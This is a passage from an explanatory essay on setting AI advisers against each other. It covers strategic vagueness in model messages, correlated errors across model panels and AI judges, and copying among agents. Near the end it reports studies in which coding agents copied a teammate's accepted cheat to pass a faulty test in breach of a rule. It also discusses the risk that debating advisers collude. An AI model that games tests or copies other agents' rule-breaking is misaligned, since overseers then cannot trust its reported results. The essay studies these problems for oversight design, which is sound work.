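| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models behaved almost the same whether Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them to be honest or to maximise their own payoff. They typically added their bias to the true figure, so even a user who didn't correct for it would do better than theory predicts. With a bias of 0.12, her decision would be off by 0.12, for a loss of 0.014. Under the coarse code that Crawford and Sobel's model predicts, her loss would be 0.035.

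The newer models could produce that coarse code when the researchers told them how many messages it should contain. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. The four older models never did. Although the newer models could be vague, vagueness gave them no advantage in this test.

The program that read these messages could learn each model's bias from many examples, but a user of a real product usually can't. If she can't tell whether a model exaggerates or understates, she can't correct its figures.

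### Second opinions that are not independent

The arguments for consulting opposed advisers also assume that the advisers don't all make the same mistakes, but language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

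Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

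n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this measure, the three models were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on one task. The best single model matched or beat the panel throughout. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best model alone was right 91 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent of the questions, but voting often failed to pick out the correct answer.

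Shared errors would remove much of the benefit of well-chosen biased advisers. In the earlier example from Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz's work, a decision-maker who asks two independent sceptics, and rejects a proposal only if both object, is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. If the sceptics' wrongful rejections of good proposals had a correlation of 0.56, she would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time. With two equally accurate neutral sources that were independent, she would be wrong 12 per cent of the time.

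Models of different strength share fewer errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the vote of the six leading models alone. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3 per cent, so greater independence does not always make up for lower accuracy.

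Shared errors affect debate differently from voting. The debaters must disagree, so one will defend the right answer even if both models would have chosen the wrong one. But that debater can use only the arguments it knows. By Milgrom and Roberts's logic, two copies of one model can't correct the judge when both lack the decisive fact. An AI judge can make this worse if it shares the debaters' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

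A user might instead check a human adviser's advice against an AI system. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, point out that the adviser can ask the same system and adjust his advice to offset its answer. In their model, a client averages her own estimate with the advice she receives. Suppose her estimate is 60, the adviser wants her to choose 60, and the AI system's answer is 50. If she always consults the system and weights all three numbers equally, the adviser says 70, and she ends up at 60.

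If she consults the system only 60 per cent of the time and he can't tell when, his best advice is 64. She then chooses 58 when she has consulted it and 62 when she hasn't. His control is weakest at this frequency, so a predictable second opinion limits his control most when he can't tell whether she will seek it. Whether that helps her depends on his aim, because he may be steering her towards the truth. The model assumes that she takes his figure at face value. A client who expected him to offset the AI system's answer could correct for it.

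### Advisers that copy one another

Setting advisers against each other also fails if they stop opposing one another. In economic models, this happens when they make a deal that benefits both, as when the roads and bridges committees each add 5 points to their figures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that AI agents can start behaving badly together without any deal, just by seeing what others have done.

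Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it, and forbade them to write code just to pass that test. Of the agents that saw only honest work by their teammates, 4 per cent broke this rule, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 per cent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent for the rest.

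The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent's warning and to 2 after two warnings.

These agents were teammates on coding tasks, not rival advisers, so Vaid's results do not show that debaters would collude. The agents all faced the same tests, and none gained by exposing another's cheat. In a debate, each side gains by exposing the other, which should make copying less attractive. Kenton and colleagues' training offers some evidence for this. Although their solver and critic were the same model in two roles, the critic often conceded at the start of training but rarely did by the end.

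Keeping advisers apart would prevent them from copying one another and make it harder for the roads and bridges committees to agree on a false figure. But debaters need to read each other's arguments to answer them. An overseer who wants both separation and debate could collect each adviser's answer separately before the debate begins. These answers would show whether the advisers already agreed, although agreement between models with correlated errors would still be weak evidence that they were right.
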